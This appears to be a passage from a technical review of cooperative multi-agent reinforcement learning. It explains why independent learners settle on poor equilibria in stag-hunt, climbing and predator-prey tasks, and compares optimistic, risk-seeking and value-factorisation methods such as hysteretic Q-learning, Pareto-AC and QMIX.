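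The rule about switching keeps the agents from aiming for different optimal equilibria. In the penalty game, A and C both have a best reward of 10, so agents that chose between them independently could pick different ones. But both agents receive their first 10 in the same round, so both switch in that round to the actions that produced it. A later 10 from the other equilibrium isn't strictly better, so neither agent switches again. Matignon and colleagues note that distributed Q-learning provably finds an optimal joint policy in any common-payoff game with deterministic rewards and transitions.

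### Forgiving some low rewards

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, still learns from rewards below the current estimate, but at a lower rate than from rewards above it. In their matrix games, the learning rate was 0.1 for rewards above the estimate and 0.01 for rewards below it.

Such an estimate comes to rest, on average, where the upward and downward corrections cancel. Let m be the larger learning rate divided by the smaller. In the running stag hunt, if the partner plays A with probability p, the estimate for A rests above the estimate for B when

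p > 2/(m + 2)

For an ordinary learner, m is 1 and the threshold is the familiar two-thirds. It falls to one-half at m = 2 and one-sixth at m = 10, so a hysteretic learner with m = 10 moves towards the stag even if its partner plays A only a fifth of the time. In the climbing game, once m exceeds 7, A has the highest resting point for both agents when the partner chooses actions uniformly at random.

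Lenient learners forgive low rewards only temporarily. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, argue that the maximum reward seen for an action is most informative early on, while partners are still trying all their actions. For example, an agent that plays A five times against a uniformly random partner in the climbing game has an 87% chance of seeing the reward of 11, and after twenty tries it has almost certainly seen it. Once the partner has settled on one action, the rewards vary little and the maximum adds no information.

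Their algorithm gives each action its own temperature T, which starts at 500 and falls by 0.5% every time the agent plays that action. The agent always learns from a reward at or above its current estimate. It learns from a lower reward only with probability

0.01 + 2.5^(−2T)

This probability stays close to 1% for roughly the first thousand plays of an action. It reaches one-half by about the 1,430th play, and soon afterwards the agent learns from every reward. In the climbing game, an average of 992 in 1,000 runs ended at (A,A), and almost all the rest ended at (B,B). In a mild penalty game with k = −10, every run ended at one of the two best equilibria.

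Panait and colleagues also tested the idea on evolving populations, the setting in which Wiegand described relative overgeneralization. Their algorithm evolved a separate population of actions for each of two agents, on a reward surface with a broad peak of 950 and a narrow one of 1,050. When it scored each action with a single partner, the best pair averaged 960 over 250 runs. Taking the best result from ten partners raised the average to 1,042, and starting with ten partners and later dropping to two raised it to 1,047 with the same total number of trials. On a surface with many small peaks, the number of partners made no detectable difference.

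### When luck looks like coordination

An optimistic learner attributes a low reward to a partner's mistake. If the game itself is random, a high reward may be luck, and the learner will keep repeating the action that produced it.

Two variants of the climbing game, which researchers commonly use to test for this, keep all the average rewards the same. In the partially stochastic variant, only (B,B) changes. It pays 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a steady 7. In the fully stochastic variant, every cell has two equally likely rewards:

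| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 10 or 12 | 5 or −65 | 5 or −5 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 5 or −65 | 14 or 0 | 5 or −5 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 8 or −8 | 12 or 0 | 10 or 0 |

In either variant, a distributed Q-learner eventually records 14 for B and no more than 12 for A. It then settles on B, although (B,B) gives an average reward of only 7, compared with 11 for (A,A).

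Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a more selective kind of optimism, the frequency maximum Q-value heuristic (FMQ). The agent records the highest reward each action has brought and how often that reward recurs, and it favours actions whose best reward comes often. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat later developed a more robust version, recursive FMQ, which scores an action by

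F · Qmax + (1 − F) · Q

where Qmax is the best reward so far, Q the ordinary running average and F the estimated frequency of the best reward. In the partially stochastic game, a pair that has settled on (B,B) gets 14 half the time, so B scores 0.5 · 14 + 0.5 · 7 = 10.5. A pair at (A,A) gets 11 every time, so A scores 11. The ranking is correct, though only just.

Matignon and colleagues compared five algorithms over 500 trials per game. The table gives the share of trials that ended with the best joint action, and a dash marks combinations they did not test.

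| Game | Ordinary Q-learning | WoLF-PHC | Distributed Q-learning | Hysteretic Q-learning | Recursive FMQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty game, k = 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Penalty game, k = −100 | 97% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Climbing game | 16% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Partially stochastic climbing | – | – | 7% | 82% | 100% |
| Fully stochastic climbing | – | – | – | 0% | 58% |

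WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast policy hill climbing") is a useful control. It changes its policy slowly when it is doing better than usual and quickly when it is doing worse, which makes it robust to a partner's occasional exploration. But it still estimates action values by ordinary averaging, and it never found the best joint action in the two games with large penalties. Distributed Q-learning is also robust to exploration, but it doesn't average. This contrast suggests that averaging matters more here than the disturbance from a partner's exploration. The 97% for ordinary Q-learning in the penalty game doesn't change this conclusion, because it depended on the cooling schedule and very high learning rate discussed earlier.

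The resting points of hysteretic estimates account for that algorithm's scores. Against a uniformly random partner, with the learning rates that Matignon and colleagues used, they are:

| Climbing game | Agent 1 (A, B, C) | Agent 2 (A, B, C) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.7, 3.3, 5.4 | 6.7, 4.8, 4.2 | 100% |
| Partially stochastic | 6.7, 5.3, 5.4 | 6.7, 6.1, 4.2 | 82% |
| Fully stochastic | 6.7, 5.3, 9.2 | 7.0, 8.3, 6.7 | 0% |

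In the original game, A's estimated value is clearly the highest for both agents. In the partially stochastic game, A's lead for agent 2 shrinks to about half a unit, which random fluctuations in the estimates can erase. In the fully stochastic game, agent 1 prefers C and agent 2 prefers B, so both leave A. These comparisons assume that the partner chooses uniformly at random, which is reasonable because the agents' temperature started at 5,000 and was still about 12 after two-thirds of the run.

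Lenient learners did better with random rewards. In Panait and colleagues' experiments, they reached (A,A) in 99.9% of runs of the partially stochastic game and 93.5% of runs of the fully stochastic one. FMQ succeeded in about 40% of the researchers' own runs of the fully stochastic game. In one lenient run of that game, for example, both agents first came to believe that B was worth 14 and played it often. As B's temperature fell, they began to learn from its zero rewards too, and their estimate of its value dropped. They then tried other actions, including A, whose temperature was still high, so they still learned mainly from its good rewards. Matignon and colleagues left lenient learning out of their comparison because they found its parameters too difficult to tune.

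Optimism can also make agents fail at tasks that ordinary learners solve. Matignon and colleagues tested a six-state game in which agent 1 first chooses between a safe route, which pays 7, and a risky one, which pays more than 7 if the agents then choose matching actions and k if they don't. With k = −100, ordinary Q-learners took the better route in 6% of 200 trials, while distributed and hysteretic learners took it in every trial. When k was 0 and the safe route paid 14 or 0 at random, ordinary Q-learners took the better route in every trial, while distributed Q-learners never did.

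*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends optimism to the states that follow an action. In its method, MaxMax Q-learning, an agent samples several possible next states and learns from those with the highest estimated value, which approximates what would happen if its teammates acted well. The agent can still mistake luck for good teamwork if chance, rather than a teammate, determines the next state.

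### Pareto Actor-Critic

An agent that can see its partners' actions during training doesn't have to guess whether a low reward came from a partner's action or from bad luck. It can keep a separate estimate for each joint action, averaging out the randomness, and be optimistic only about which actions its partners will choose. Christianos and colleagues built Pareto Actor-Critic (Pareto-AC) on this principle.

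Let Gᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) be agent i's expected return when it follows policy πᵢ and the other agents follow π₋ᵢ. For any policy of its own, the agent imagines that the others respond with the policies that are best for agent i:

π₋ᵢ⁺ ∈ argmax over π₋ᵢ of Gᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

It then chooses πᵢ to maximise Gᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ⁺). In a no-conflict game, the joint policy that is best for agent i is best for everyone, so at the optimum the imagined partners are also doing what is best for themselves.

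Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents act according to their current policies and record the joint actions and rewards.
2. Each agent's critic updates its estimate Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for the joint action that the agents actually played. Its target is r + γ max Q̂(s′, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ), where the maximum runs over the others' actions, aᵢ′ is the agent's own next action and Q̂ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly.
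3. For each sampled action of its own, the agent looks up the combination of partner actions a₋ᵢ⁺ that gives the highest estimate.
4. The actor minimises the average of −log π(aᵢ | oᵢ) · [Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ⁺) − V(s)], where oᵢ is what the agent has observed and V(s) is a baseline that reduces noise.

The loss has the same form as in MAA2C, the ordinary centralised-critic method, but evaluates the agent's action alongside the partners' best actions rather than the ones they took. After training, each agent needs only its own policy and observations.

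In the running stag hunt example, the critic learns the payoff table. Against a uniformly random partner, an ordinary learner values A at 2 and B at 2.5. A Pareto-AC agent values A at 4 and B at 3, regardless of its partner's current policy. The slope is therefore a constant 1 instead of 3y − 2. With direct steps of size 0.1, both agents' probability of choosing A rises from 0.5 to 1 in five steps, and they converge to (A,A) from every starting point.

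Entropy bonuses then no longer change the outcome. With an entropy coefficient of t, the agent plays A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/t)), which is 56% at t = 4 and more than 99.9% at t = 0.1. As t falls, the agents shift smoothly to hunting stag, whereas ordinary learners on the same schedule end up hunting hare.

Pareto-AC is a cleaner test of the explanation than distributed Q-learning. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners also learned the value of every combination of actions, but they failed because they weighted those values by their partners' past behavior. Pareto-AC uses the same information without that weighting.

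### Results against other algorithms

Christianos and colleagues compared Pareto-AC with seven other algorithms on the penalty game with k = −100 and on the climbing game with two and three agents, using five seeds each. Only Pareto-AC reached a best equilibrium in all three games. Friends Q-learning failed only in the penalty game, while MAPPO and MAA2C failed only in the two climbing games. QPLEX, which combines the agents' individual action values into a joint value, failed only in the three-agent climbing game.

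On the 21 two-by-two no-conflict games, Pareto-AC and Friends Q-learning found the best equilibrium with all five seeds, including in the three games that MAA2C and independent Q-learning failed to solve consistently. The payoffs guarantee this result if the critic is accurate. Both agents get their highest reward, 4, in the same cell, so the maximum for the action leading there is 4 and the maximum for the other action is at most 3. These results confirm that replacing the average with the maximum removes the failure, but they don't show how the algorithm performs in games where actions have the same maximum.

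The penalty game has such a tie. In Friends Q-learning, each agent estimates the value of every joint action and plays its part of the one with the highest estimate. (A,A) and (C,C) are both worth 10, so small errors in each agent's network determine which one it chooses. If the agents mismatch and receive −100, they lower their estimates for (A,C) or (C,A), but each agent still uses only its highest estimate, so the penalty doesn't change its choice. If each agent independently chose A or C with equal probability, the pair would average −45.

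Pareto-AC solved the penalty game, and Christianos and colleagues credit its policy network, which learns to settle on one of the equivalent equilibria. This explanation seems incomplete, because with an exact critic, A and C have the same advantage for each agent whatever its partner does, so nothing in the loss leads the agents to settle on the same one. If each run had an even chance of success, all five seeds would succeed only once in 32 attempts. Something in training probably links the two agents' choices. The critics may learn most accurately about the joint actions the pair plays most often, so if both agents leaned towards A, (A,A) would look better than the less familiar (C,C).

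### Overestimation and the number of agents

In games with many steps, taking a maximum can also make overestimates accumulate. The critic's estimates contain errors, and the maximum tends to select an estimate that is too high. If four partner actions are all worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest estimate averages about 1. The critic then uses this inflated value as the target for the previous state, where it takes another maximum.

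Christianos and colleagues reduce the inflation with N-step returns. The target adds up the next N rewards the agents actually received and applies the maximum only to the state after that:

rᵗ + γ rᵗ⁺¹ + … + γᴺ⁻¹ rᵗ⁺ᴺ⁻¹ + γᴺ max Q̂(sᵗ⁺ᴺ, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

In a two-agent foraging task, N = 1 produced inflated estimates and much lower returns, while values of 2, 5 and 10 gave returns close to the maximum. The correction also makes the estimates depend partly on the partners' real behaviour, since the later rewards in the sum come from the actions they actually took. With a very large N, the critic learns the value of following the current policies after the first step, but the actor still assumes the best partner actions for that first step, so the method still differs from MAA2C.

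The maximum also becomes harder to compute as the team grows. If each agent has four actions, an agent with one partner has four possibilities to check in each state, while an agent with nine partners has 4⁹, or 262,144. The researchers keep the network small by feeding it the partners' actions as inputs, but the network still has to evaluate every combination.

Their approximation, PACDCG, represents the joint value as a sum of one term per agent and one per pair of agents, and finds a joint action with a high value by passing messages between the agents in this graph. It solved the penalty game and the two-agent climbing game but settled on a dominated equilibrium with three agents. Christianos and colleagues attribute the failure to the pairwise terms, which cannot fully represent a reward that depends on all three agents at once. PACDCG also requires a common reward, so it would not apply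 to the stag hunt. Computing the maximum faster also doesn't help a large team find a rare joint action. Ten agents choosing uniformly among four actions each would choose a particular combination about once in a million tries.

### Clipping the advantage

*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* proposes a much simpler change. In actor-critic methods, an action's advantage is the return minus the critic's prediction. The optimistic version sets negative advantages to zero, so the agent learns only from results better than the critic predicted.

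In the running stag hunt, if both agents start by choosing stag (A) and hare (B) with equal probability, the average reward is 2.25. An agent's advantages are then 1.75 at (A,A), −2.25 when it hunts stag alone, 0.75 when it hunts hare alone and −0.25 at (B,B). The advantages average −0.25 for A and 0.25 for B. Setting the negative advantages to zero changes these averages to 0.875 and 0.375, and changes the slope of the policy's score from −1/8 to +1/8.

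Clipping doesn't always reverse the first preference. In the climbing game, the average reward under uniform play is −3.4, so a reward of 0 counts as better than expected. Agent 1's clipped averages are 6.0 for A, 4.6 for B and 7.1 for C, so it prefers C, while agent 2 prefers B. Later updates and sampling noise can still change where a run ends, but the effect of this form of optimism depends on the agents' average reward at the start.

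The paper proves that clipping retains optimality at a fixed point of the updates. In experiments on 19 larger tasks, including simulated robots and Overcooked, the method beat strong baselines on 13 and matched them on the rest. Like the other methods, it can reinforce actions that were rewarded by chance. In the partially stochastic climbing game, for example, a pair that had settled on (B,B) would learn from every reward of 14 and ignore every reward of 0.

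### Optimism as a taste for risk

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives these methods a common mathematical form. It uses the entropic risk measure described earlier, with a positive β. That measure has a second reading. It equals the highest value of

(expected return under an imagined policy) − (1/β) · (divergence of the imagined policy from the real one)

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A risk-seeking agent therefore acts as if its partners would deviate towards better actions, but it pays a price for imagining behaviour far from what they really do.

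With β = 1 and a uniformly random partner in the stag hunt, the agent evaluates A as if the partner played A 98% of the time. The expected reward is then 3.93, and subtracting the penalty of 0.60 gives A a value of 3.3. The same calculation gives B a value of 2.6. The values of A and B approach 2 and 2.5 as β approaches 0, and they approach 4 and 3, the values Pareto-AC uses, as β grows without limit. In the climbing game, both agents prefer A as their first action once β exceeds about 0.13.

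The paper derives a policy gradient for this objective and tests it in two settings. In a small two-agent grid with exact calculations, risk-neutral agents mostly settled on a safe equilibrium, while optimistic agents mostly reached the best one, which carries a penalty of 10 if either agent deviates. In the second setting, two agents balanced a ball on a table they controlled together. The best optimistic setting averaged 169.2 over ten seeds, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. These differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, so the grid results are better evidence.

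The theory applies optimism to partners' actions but takes an ordinary average over random transitions. A decentralised agent doesn't see its partners' actions, so it cannot separate their effects from chance. The decentralised algorithm therefore assumes deterministic transitions. The whole framework also assumes that all agents receive identical rewards.

Earlier theorems by Mohammadi and colleagues show that strong enough risk-seeking also moves large populations from the maximin equilibrium to the payoff-dominant one in the long run. In symmetric two-action games, a single cutoff value of β separates the two outcomes.

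The cutoff depends on which mistakes agents tend to make. If every mistake is equally likely, the cutoff in the running stag hunt example is about 0.28, which is also where A becomes the better reply to a partner who chooses uniformly at random. Under Boltzmann choice, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, and the corresponding formula gives a cutoff of about 0.42. If one equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin, the population selects it at every β, so risk-seeking is neither necessary nor harmful in that case.

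### Stubborn partners and conflicting interests

An optimistic agent can lead an ordinary one to the stag outcome, (A,A). Suppose that in the running game agent 1 uses Pareto-AC and agent 2 follows its ordinary gradient. Both start with a 0.5 probability of choosing A and use a step size of 0.1. Agent 2's probability of A first falls to 0.43. By then agent 1's has reached 0.7, which is above the two-thirds threshold, so agent 2's starts to rise and both agents end at (A,A).

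Optimism can lower an agent's payoff when its partner never learns. If the partner always hunts hare (B), a Pareto-AC agent that knows the payoff table still values A at 4 and B at 3, so it plays A and earns 0 every round instead of the 2 it would earn from B. A hysteretic learner with rates of 0.1 and 0.01 makes a similar but milder mistake. Against a partner whose probability of playing A stays at 30%, it prefers A, which earns 1.2 on average, to B, which earns 2.3.

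When interests conflict, the assumption fails even if every agent learns. In the Battle of the Sexes, each agent assumes the other will go along with its own preferred equilibrium, so agent 1 plays A, agent 2 plays B, and both get nothing. Their estimates don't change, because taking the maximum discards the zero payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same assumption makes defection look even better. Each agent expects 5 from defecting against a cooperator and 3 from cooperating, so both defect and receive 1.

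In the stag hunt, the maximum already allows for such an unrealistic partner. A Pareto-AC agent values B at 3 by assuming that its partner hunts the stag alone and receives nothing. This does no harm in a no-conflict game, because the agent's best outcome still ranks first and is also the best for its partner. Christianos and colleagues therefore restrict the algorithm to no-conflict games, and they suggest replacing the maximum with a minimax rule for games of pure competition.

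Mohammadi and colleagues simulated a milder conflict between two populations of 100 agents each. Members of the first population get 7 at one equilibrium and 4 at the other, while members of the second get 5 and 6. As the first population became more risk-seeking, more of the 250 runs at each setting ended near the equilibrium it preferred. Neither equilibrium Pareto-dominates the other, so the first population's optimism helped it at the second's expense.

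## Whether the explanation holds in larger tasks

Agents in a matrix game face the same choice in every round, but in a task with many states they first have to reach a position where they can coordinate. The explanation still applies if agents in that position receive less reward, on average, from attempting the joint action than from holding back.

In larger tasks, a team could end up at a poor outcome for other reasons, even if its members' random actions did no harm. A neural network may be unable to represent the payoffs, the agents may never try the good joint action, or a reward shared by many agents may be too noisy to learn from.

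### Boulder Push and Level-Based Foraging

Christianos and colleagues also tested Pareto-AC, their optimistic actor-critic method, in two grid worlds. They compared it with the same seven algorithms as in the matrix games, again over five seeds.

In Boulder Push, two agents on an eight-by-eight grid have to push a boulder to the edge. The boulder moves only if both agents stand in the right places and push in the same direction at once. Each successful push gives a reward of 0.1, pushing alone gives a penalty of 0.1, and finishing the task gives a reward of 1. The best joint policy needs 3.5 pushes on average, so each agent's average return is 1.35.

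In Level-Based Foraging, each agent has a level, and so does the single food item. An attempt to collect the food succeeds only if the levels of the participating agents add up to at least the food's level. A successful attempt earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while a failed attempt penalizes every agent by 0.6. Episodes last at most 25 steps. In the two-agent version, both agents must always collect the food together, but in the three-agent version a smaller group is sometimes enough.

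The average-reward calculation from the matrix games applies most directly to two-agent foraging. If both agents are next to the food and the partner picks uniformly among its four moves and the collecting action, trying to collect gives an average immediate reward of −0.28. Holding back gives −0.12, because the partner sometimes tries alone and fails. Collecting is the better choice only if the partner tries it more than 27% of the time. If neither agent ever tries to collect the food, they are at an equilibrium with a return of zero.

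In this version, only Pareto-AC and PACDCG, its approximation for larger teams, scored clearly above zero. With three agents, Pareto-AC came close to the maximum of 1. PACDCG and MAPPO reached about 0.6, apparently because they failed whenever the food required all three agents.

Friends Q-learning agents are as optimistic about their partners as Pareto-AC agents, yet they failed in the two-agent version. Overestimation may be the reason, since Pareto-AC also scored much lower there when its critic looked only one step ahead. Removing the average over partners may therefore be necessary but not sufficient in this task.

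In Boulder Push, Pareto-AC earned the highest returns. VDN and QMIX, which combine each agent's value into a team value, also learned to finish the task, but less reliably. PACDCG's final returns were only slightly above zero.

The rewards may explain why VDN and QMIX did better here than in foraging. If the partner is in place and moves at random, it pushes the right way a quarter of the time, so an early push yields −0.05 on average. The last push also brings the reward of 1, so it yields +0.2 on average. Agents can therefore learn the last push against a random partner, and its value can then make the push before it worthwhile. Foraging has only one rewarded step, so agents cannot learn it in stages like this.

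Pareto-AC's returns in Boulder Push were negative during the first half of training. An agent that never touched the boulder would have scored zero, so an ordinary learner would have had a reason to stop pushing. Christianos and colleagues take the negative returns as evidence that Pareto-AC keeps exploring promising joint actions despite early penalties.

That reading is plausible, but the entropy bonus could also explain the early returns. Its coefficient started at 0.8, eight times the penalty for a failed push, and fell throughout training. Agents that still act largely at random will sometimes push alone. Comparing the early returns with those of untrained policies would show whether Pareto-AC pushed more often than chance. Either way, the agents went through a long period in which trying to cooperate brought lower returns than doing nothing, as the explanation requires.

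### Predator-prey with a penalty for hunting alone

Predator-prey tasks allow a more systematic test because researchers can vary only the penalty. *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its version as an extension of the stag hunt. Two agents that capture prey together receive a reward of 10, and an agent that tries alone receives a penalty.

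In *Deep Coordination Graphs*, Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019) used a task with eight hunters and eight prey on a ten-by-ten grid. Each hunter sees only the five-by-five area around it. Two hunters next to the same prey catch it if both choose the catch action. Each catch gives a reward of 10 and removes both hunters and the prey from the grid, so the team can catch at most four prey, for a return of 40.

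| Penalty for a lone attempt | VDN | Deep coordination graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | As good as the coordination graph | Solves the task |
| Between 0 and 1.5 | Less reliable as the penalty grows | Solves the task |
| 1.5 | Fails completely | Solves the task |
| 2 | Return of 0 | Solves the task in every run |

At a penalty of 2, QMIX and independent Q-learning also had a return of 0. A deep coordination graph has the same structure as PACDCG's critic, which has values for pairs of agents as well as for individuals. Without the pairwise values it is the same as VDN, so comparing it with VDN isolates the effect of those values.

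Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *UneVEn*, derive when catching looks bad on average. Let r be the team's reward for a joint catch, p the size of the penalty for a lone attempt, and q the probability that the partner tries to catch. Catching yields qr − (1 − q)p, and holding back yields −qp because the partner may fail alone. Ignoring later rewards, catching is worse if

r < p(1/q − 2)

If the partner chooses uniformly among three actions, this happens when the penalty exceeds the reward. If the partner catches more than half the time, no penalty is large enough to make it happen.

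The formula alone overestimates the penalty at which VDN fails in Böhmer and colleagues' task. A hunter next to a prey has at most five available actions, since it cannot move into the prey's square. A random partner beside the same prey therefore tries to catch it at least one time in five. At that rate, catching should look worthwhile until the penalty reaches 3.3, but VDN failed at 1.5.

Many early attempts, however, happen with no second hunter nearby. If the hunters were scattered at random, another would be beside the same prey only about a fifth of the time. A network that had not yet learned to check for a second hunter would start to avoid catching at a penalty of about 0.4. The observed breakdown lies between 0.4 and 3.3, which fits a network that learns to check gradually. Falling exploration adds to the problem because, at a penalty of 2, if the partner still favours another action,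 catching looks worthwhile only while ε is above about 0.71.

Gupta and colleagues' own task requires three hunters to attempt a capture at the same moment. A capture earns a reward of 1, and an attempt by one or two hunters incurs a penalty between 0.004 and 0.016. Over six seeds, VDN solved the task with a penalty of 0.004 but failed with penalties of 0.008 and above.

Such small penalties can matter because a capture succeeds only if two partners attempt it at once. If each partner beside the prey attempts a capture one time in ten, both do so only one time in a hundred, so a penalty above 0.0125 makes attempting look worse than waiting.

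Some difficult team tasks lack this structure. Böhmer and colleagues concluded that relative overgeneralization probably does not occur in the standard StarCraft benchmark, in which teams of units fight each other. Gupta and colleagues note that the benchmark's default reward does not penalize a team for losing its own units. When they weighted those losses as heavily as enemy losses, VDN, QMIX and several newer methods failed on many maps, including ones that are normally easy.

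### Can the network represent the payoffs?

VDN and QMIX belong to a family of methods called value factorisation. Each agent's network assigns a value Qᵢ to each of its own actions, and the method combines these into an estimate of the team's value. VDN adds them up. QMIX uses a more flexible mixing function, Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ), but requires that

∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0

for every agent. Raising any agent's own value can therefore never lower the team's estimated value. This lets each agent choose its action separately, because the individually best actions together maximise Q_tot.

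The restriction also means that an agent's ranking of its actions cannot depend on what its partner does. QMIX therefore cannot correctly represent a single predator-prey encounter in which the reward is 10 if both agents catch, −2 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If agent 1 assigns a higher value to catching than to waiting, QMIX's estimate for a lone catch by agent 1 cannot be lower than its estimate for joint waiting, although the true rewards are −2 and 0. If agent 1 assigns a higher value to waiting, the estimate for a joint catch cannot be higher than the estimate for a lone catch by agent 2, although the true rewards are 10 and −2.

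Failing to fit the matrix does not always mean choosing the wrong action. Training minimises the squared error over the joint actions that the agents actually try, so the fit depends on how often they catch. The best possible fits are:

| Joint action | True reward | VDN, each catches 10% of the time | QMIX, each catches 10% of the time | QMIX, each catches 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 10 | −1.3 | 10 | −1.8 |
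| One catches | −2 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Neither catches | 0 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |

When each agent catches 10% of the time, VDN already assigns a higher value to waiting than to catching. An ideal QMIX still assigns the higher value to catching at that rate, and switches to waiting only below about 5%. Real networks may switch at a higher catch rate than the ideal because they do not find the best fit.

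For VDN, limited representation is hardly a rival explanation, because it makes VDN average over the partner's actions, as an independent learner does. VDN's network cannot express that catching is good only when the partner also catches. When agents explore independently, its best fit values each action, up to a constant, by its average reward against the partner's current behaviour. In this matrix, VDN therefore ranks catching higher if the partner catches more than one time in seven, the same threshold as for an independent learner.

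*Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found a similar effect when it tested which networks could reconstruct a penalty game for n agents. None reproduced the whole game, and all had trouble with its two best joint actions. The paper attributes the errors of one group of networks to the larger number of joint actions that carry a penalty. With six agents, for example, two combinations of the high-reward actions earn the best reward and 62 earn the penalty.

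Varying the networks and the exploration separately would show whether the obstacle is representation or averaging over partners. If it is representation, networks that can represent every payoff should succeed without any change in exploration, and restricted networks should keep failing however the agents explore. If it is averaging, restricted networks should succeed once partners try the cooperative action often enough.

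Gupta and colleagues made both observations. QPLEX and QTRAN, which are meant to overcome the restriction, failed at the higher penalties. So did WQMIX, which learns an unrestricted value function alongside the restricted one. UneVEn succeeded at every penalty, even though it adds up individual values as VDN does. It learns several versions of the task with different rewards at once, and early in training its agents often act on the versions they have already solved. Like Tang and colleagues' randomised rewards, this makes partners cooperate more often than the original rewards would. When the agents acted only on the original task, the method failed at penalties of 0.012 and 0.016.

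A more expressive network can still help. Böhmer and colleagues added pairwise terms that let the network value a catch differently depending on the partner's action, and this turned complete failure into success. The experiment supports both explanations, since the pairwise terms remove both the restriction and the averaging.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a method can represent the payoffs and still settle on a poor action. The joint action that currently looks best affects training, for example because agents try it most often. Tao and colleagues call a joint action stable if it still looks best after the training it influences. They show that QPLEX can have several stable joint actions that are not optimal.

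Their remedy changes the payoffs in rounds. In one example, two agents receive 8 at (A,A), 3 at (B,B) and 5 at (C,C). They lose 12 if only one plays A and receive 0 if one plays B and the other C. Against a random partner, A averages −5.3, B −3 and C −2.3, so the agents first choose C. The method then subtracts 5, the reward at (C,C), from every payoff and replaces negative results with 0. Only (A,A) still has a positive payoff, 3, so A now has the highest average.

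Tao and colleagues tested this on a predator-prey task with eight agents, where a capture needs at least two. Every method did well without a penalty. At penalties of 2 and 5, most existing methods learned to avoid capturing and earned returns of about zero. The new method, which clips the payoffs, performed best even at a penalty of 5. Clipping changes what the averages favour, so this result fits the averaging explanation.

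### Do the agents ever try the good joint action?

A team cannot learn the value of a joint action it has never tried. To test this explanation, one could record how often agents try the joint action during training. If they try it many times and still abandon it, the cause cannot be a failure to discover it. If they almost never try it, averaging over partners may never affect what they learn.

Indirect evidence comes from all three predator-prey studies, where methods that failed under a large penalty learned to capture prey without a penalty. Removing the penalty does not make agents that act at random any more likely to capture prey together, so discovery alone was not the obstacle in those tasks. But the penalty can still cause a discovery problem later in training, because agents that have learned to avoid capturing rarely try it together.

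When Böhmer and colleagues connected only some pairs of agents in their coordination graph, some runs found nearly optimal policies and others ended with a return of zero. They suggest that in the failed runs, only unconnected pairs may have happened to catch prey early on, and the agents may have stopped trying before connected pairs could succeed.

Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, measured how much of a task the agents had explored. Two predators chased two prey on a grid, and each pair's centralised learner kept a table of values for all 25 joint actions in every state. They compared two ways for the predators to choose actions from their table. Each predator could average the values over its partner's possible actions, or both could take the joint action with the highest value.

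On a five-by-five grid with fast prey and unlimited stamina, taking the best joint action instead of averaging cut capture time by 42%. On an eight-by-eight grid, it did not help in any setting. After the same 200,000 training episodes, the agents had visited only about half of the larger grid's 11.3 million states, most of them once or twice, and had mostly never tried the best joint action. Removing averaging therefore helped only where the agents had explored enough.

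In that task, a predator can capture prey alone, so the task does not test whether a team settles on a dominated equilibrium. A similar record of joint actions in a task that penalizes lone attempts would be more informative, but nobody appears to have published one.

Tao and colleagues' randomly generated matrix games show where discovery does become the main obstacle. Only as many joint actions earn a positive reward as each agent has actions, and all others carry large penalties:

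| Agents | Actions each | Share of joint actions with a positive reward | Result of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 in 25 | Always finds the best |
| 5 | 5 | 1 in 625 | Usually finds the best |
| 5 | 8 | 1 in 4,096 | Often fails, though less than other methods |

Christianos and colleagues avoided large teams in their high-penalty tasks for this reason. They estimate that ten agents on a twenty-by-twenty grid could face 10²⁶ states, each with more than a million joint actions.

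A centralised controller that chooses every agent's action could help separate the explanations, because it has no partner to be uncertain about. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested one on a predator-prey task with a penalty, and it did not learn to capture prey properly. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of learning from all the agents' observations joined together. The result is evidence against uncertainty about partners as the cause, unless the controller samples each agent's action independently, in which case the averaging problem would also occur inside the controller.

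### Is credit for a shared reward too noisy?

When eight hunters share one reward, a hunter that makes a good choice may receive a low reward because two others failed elsewhere on the grid. With enough of this noise, it might not learn which of its actions help.

If noise is the problem, larger batches should help the agents learn to cooperate, whereas if catching has a lower average reward, they should make the agents abandon it more consistently. In the stag hunt, agents with exact gradients and no noise still reach the worse equilibrium from a uniform start, so noise is not necessary for the failure. Nobody appears to have tested this in predator-prey by varying only the batch size.

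In the experiments without a penalty, the standard methods learn even though hunters still share the reward for catches elsewhere, so most of the credit problem remains. In Böhmer and colleagues' task, a penalty of 2 adds relatively little noise compared with rewards of 10. In Gupta and colleagues' task, penalties of about 0.01 stop VDN from learning to earn rewards of 1. Noise from teammates' rewards is unlikely to explain such a sharp change.

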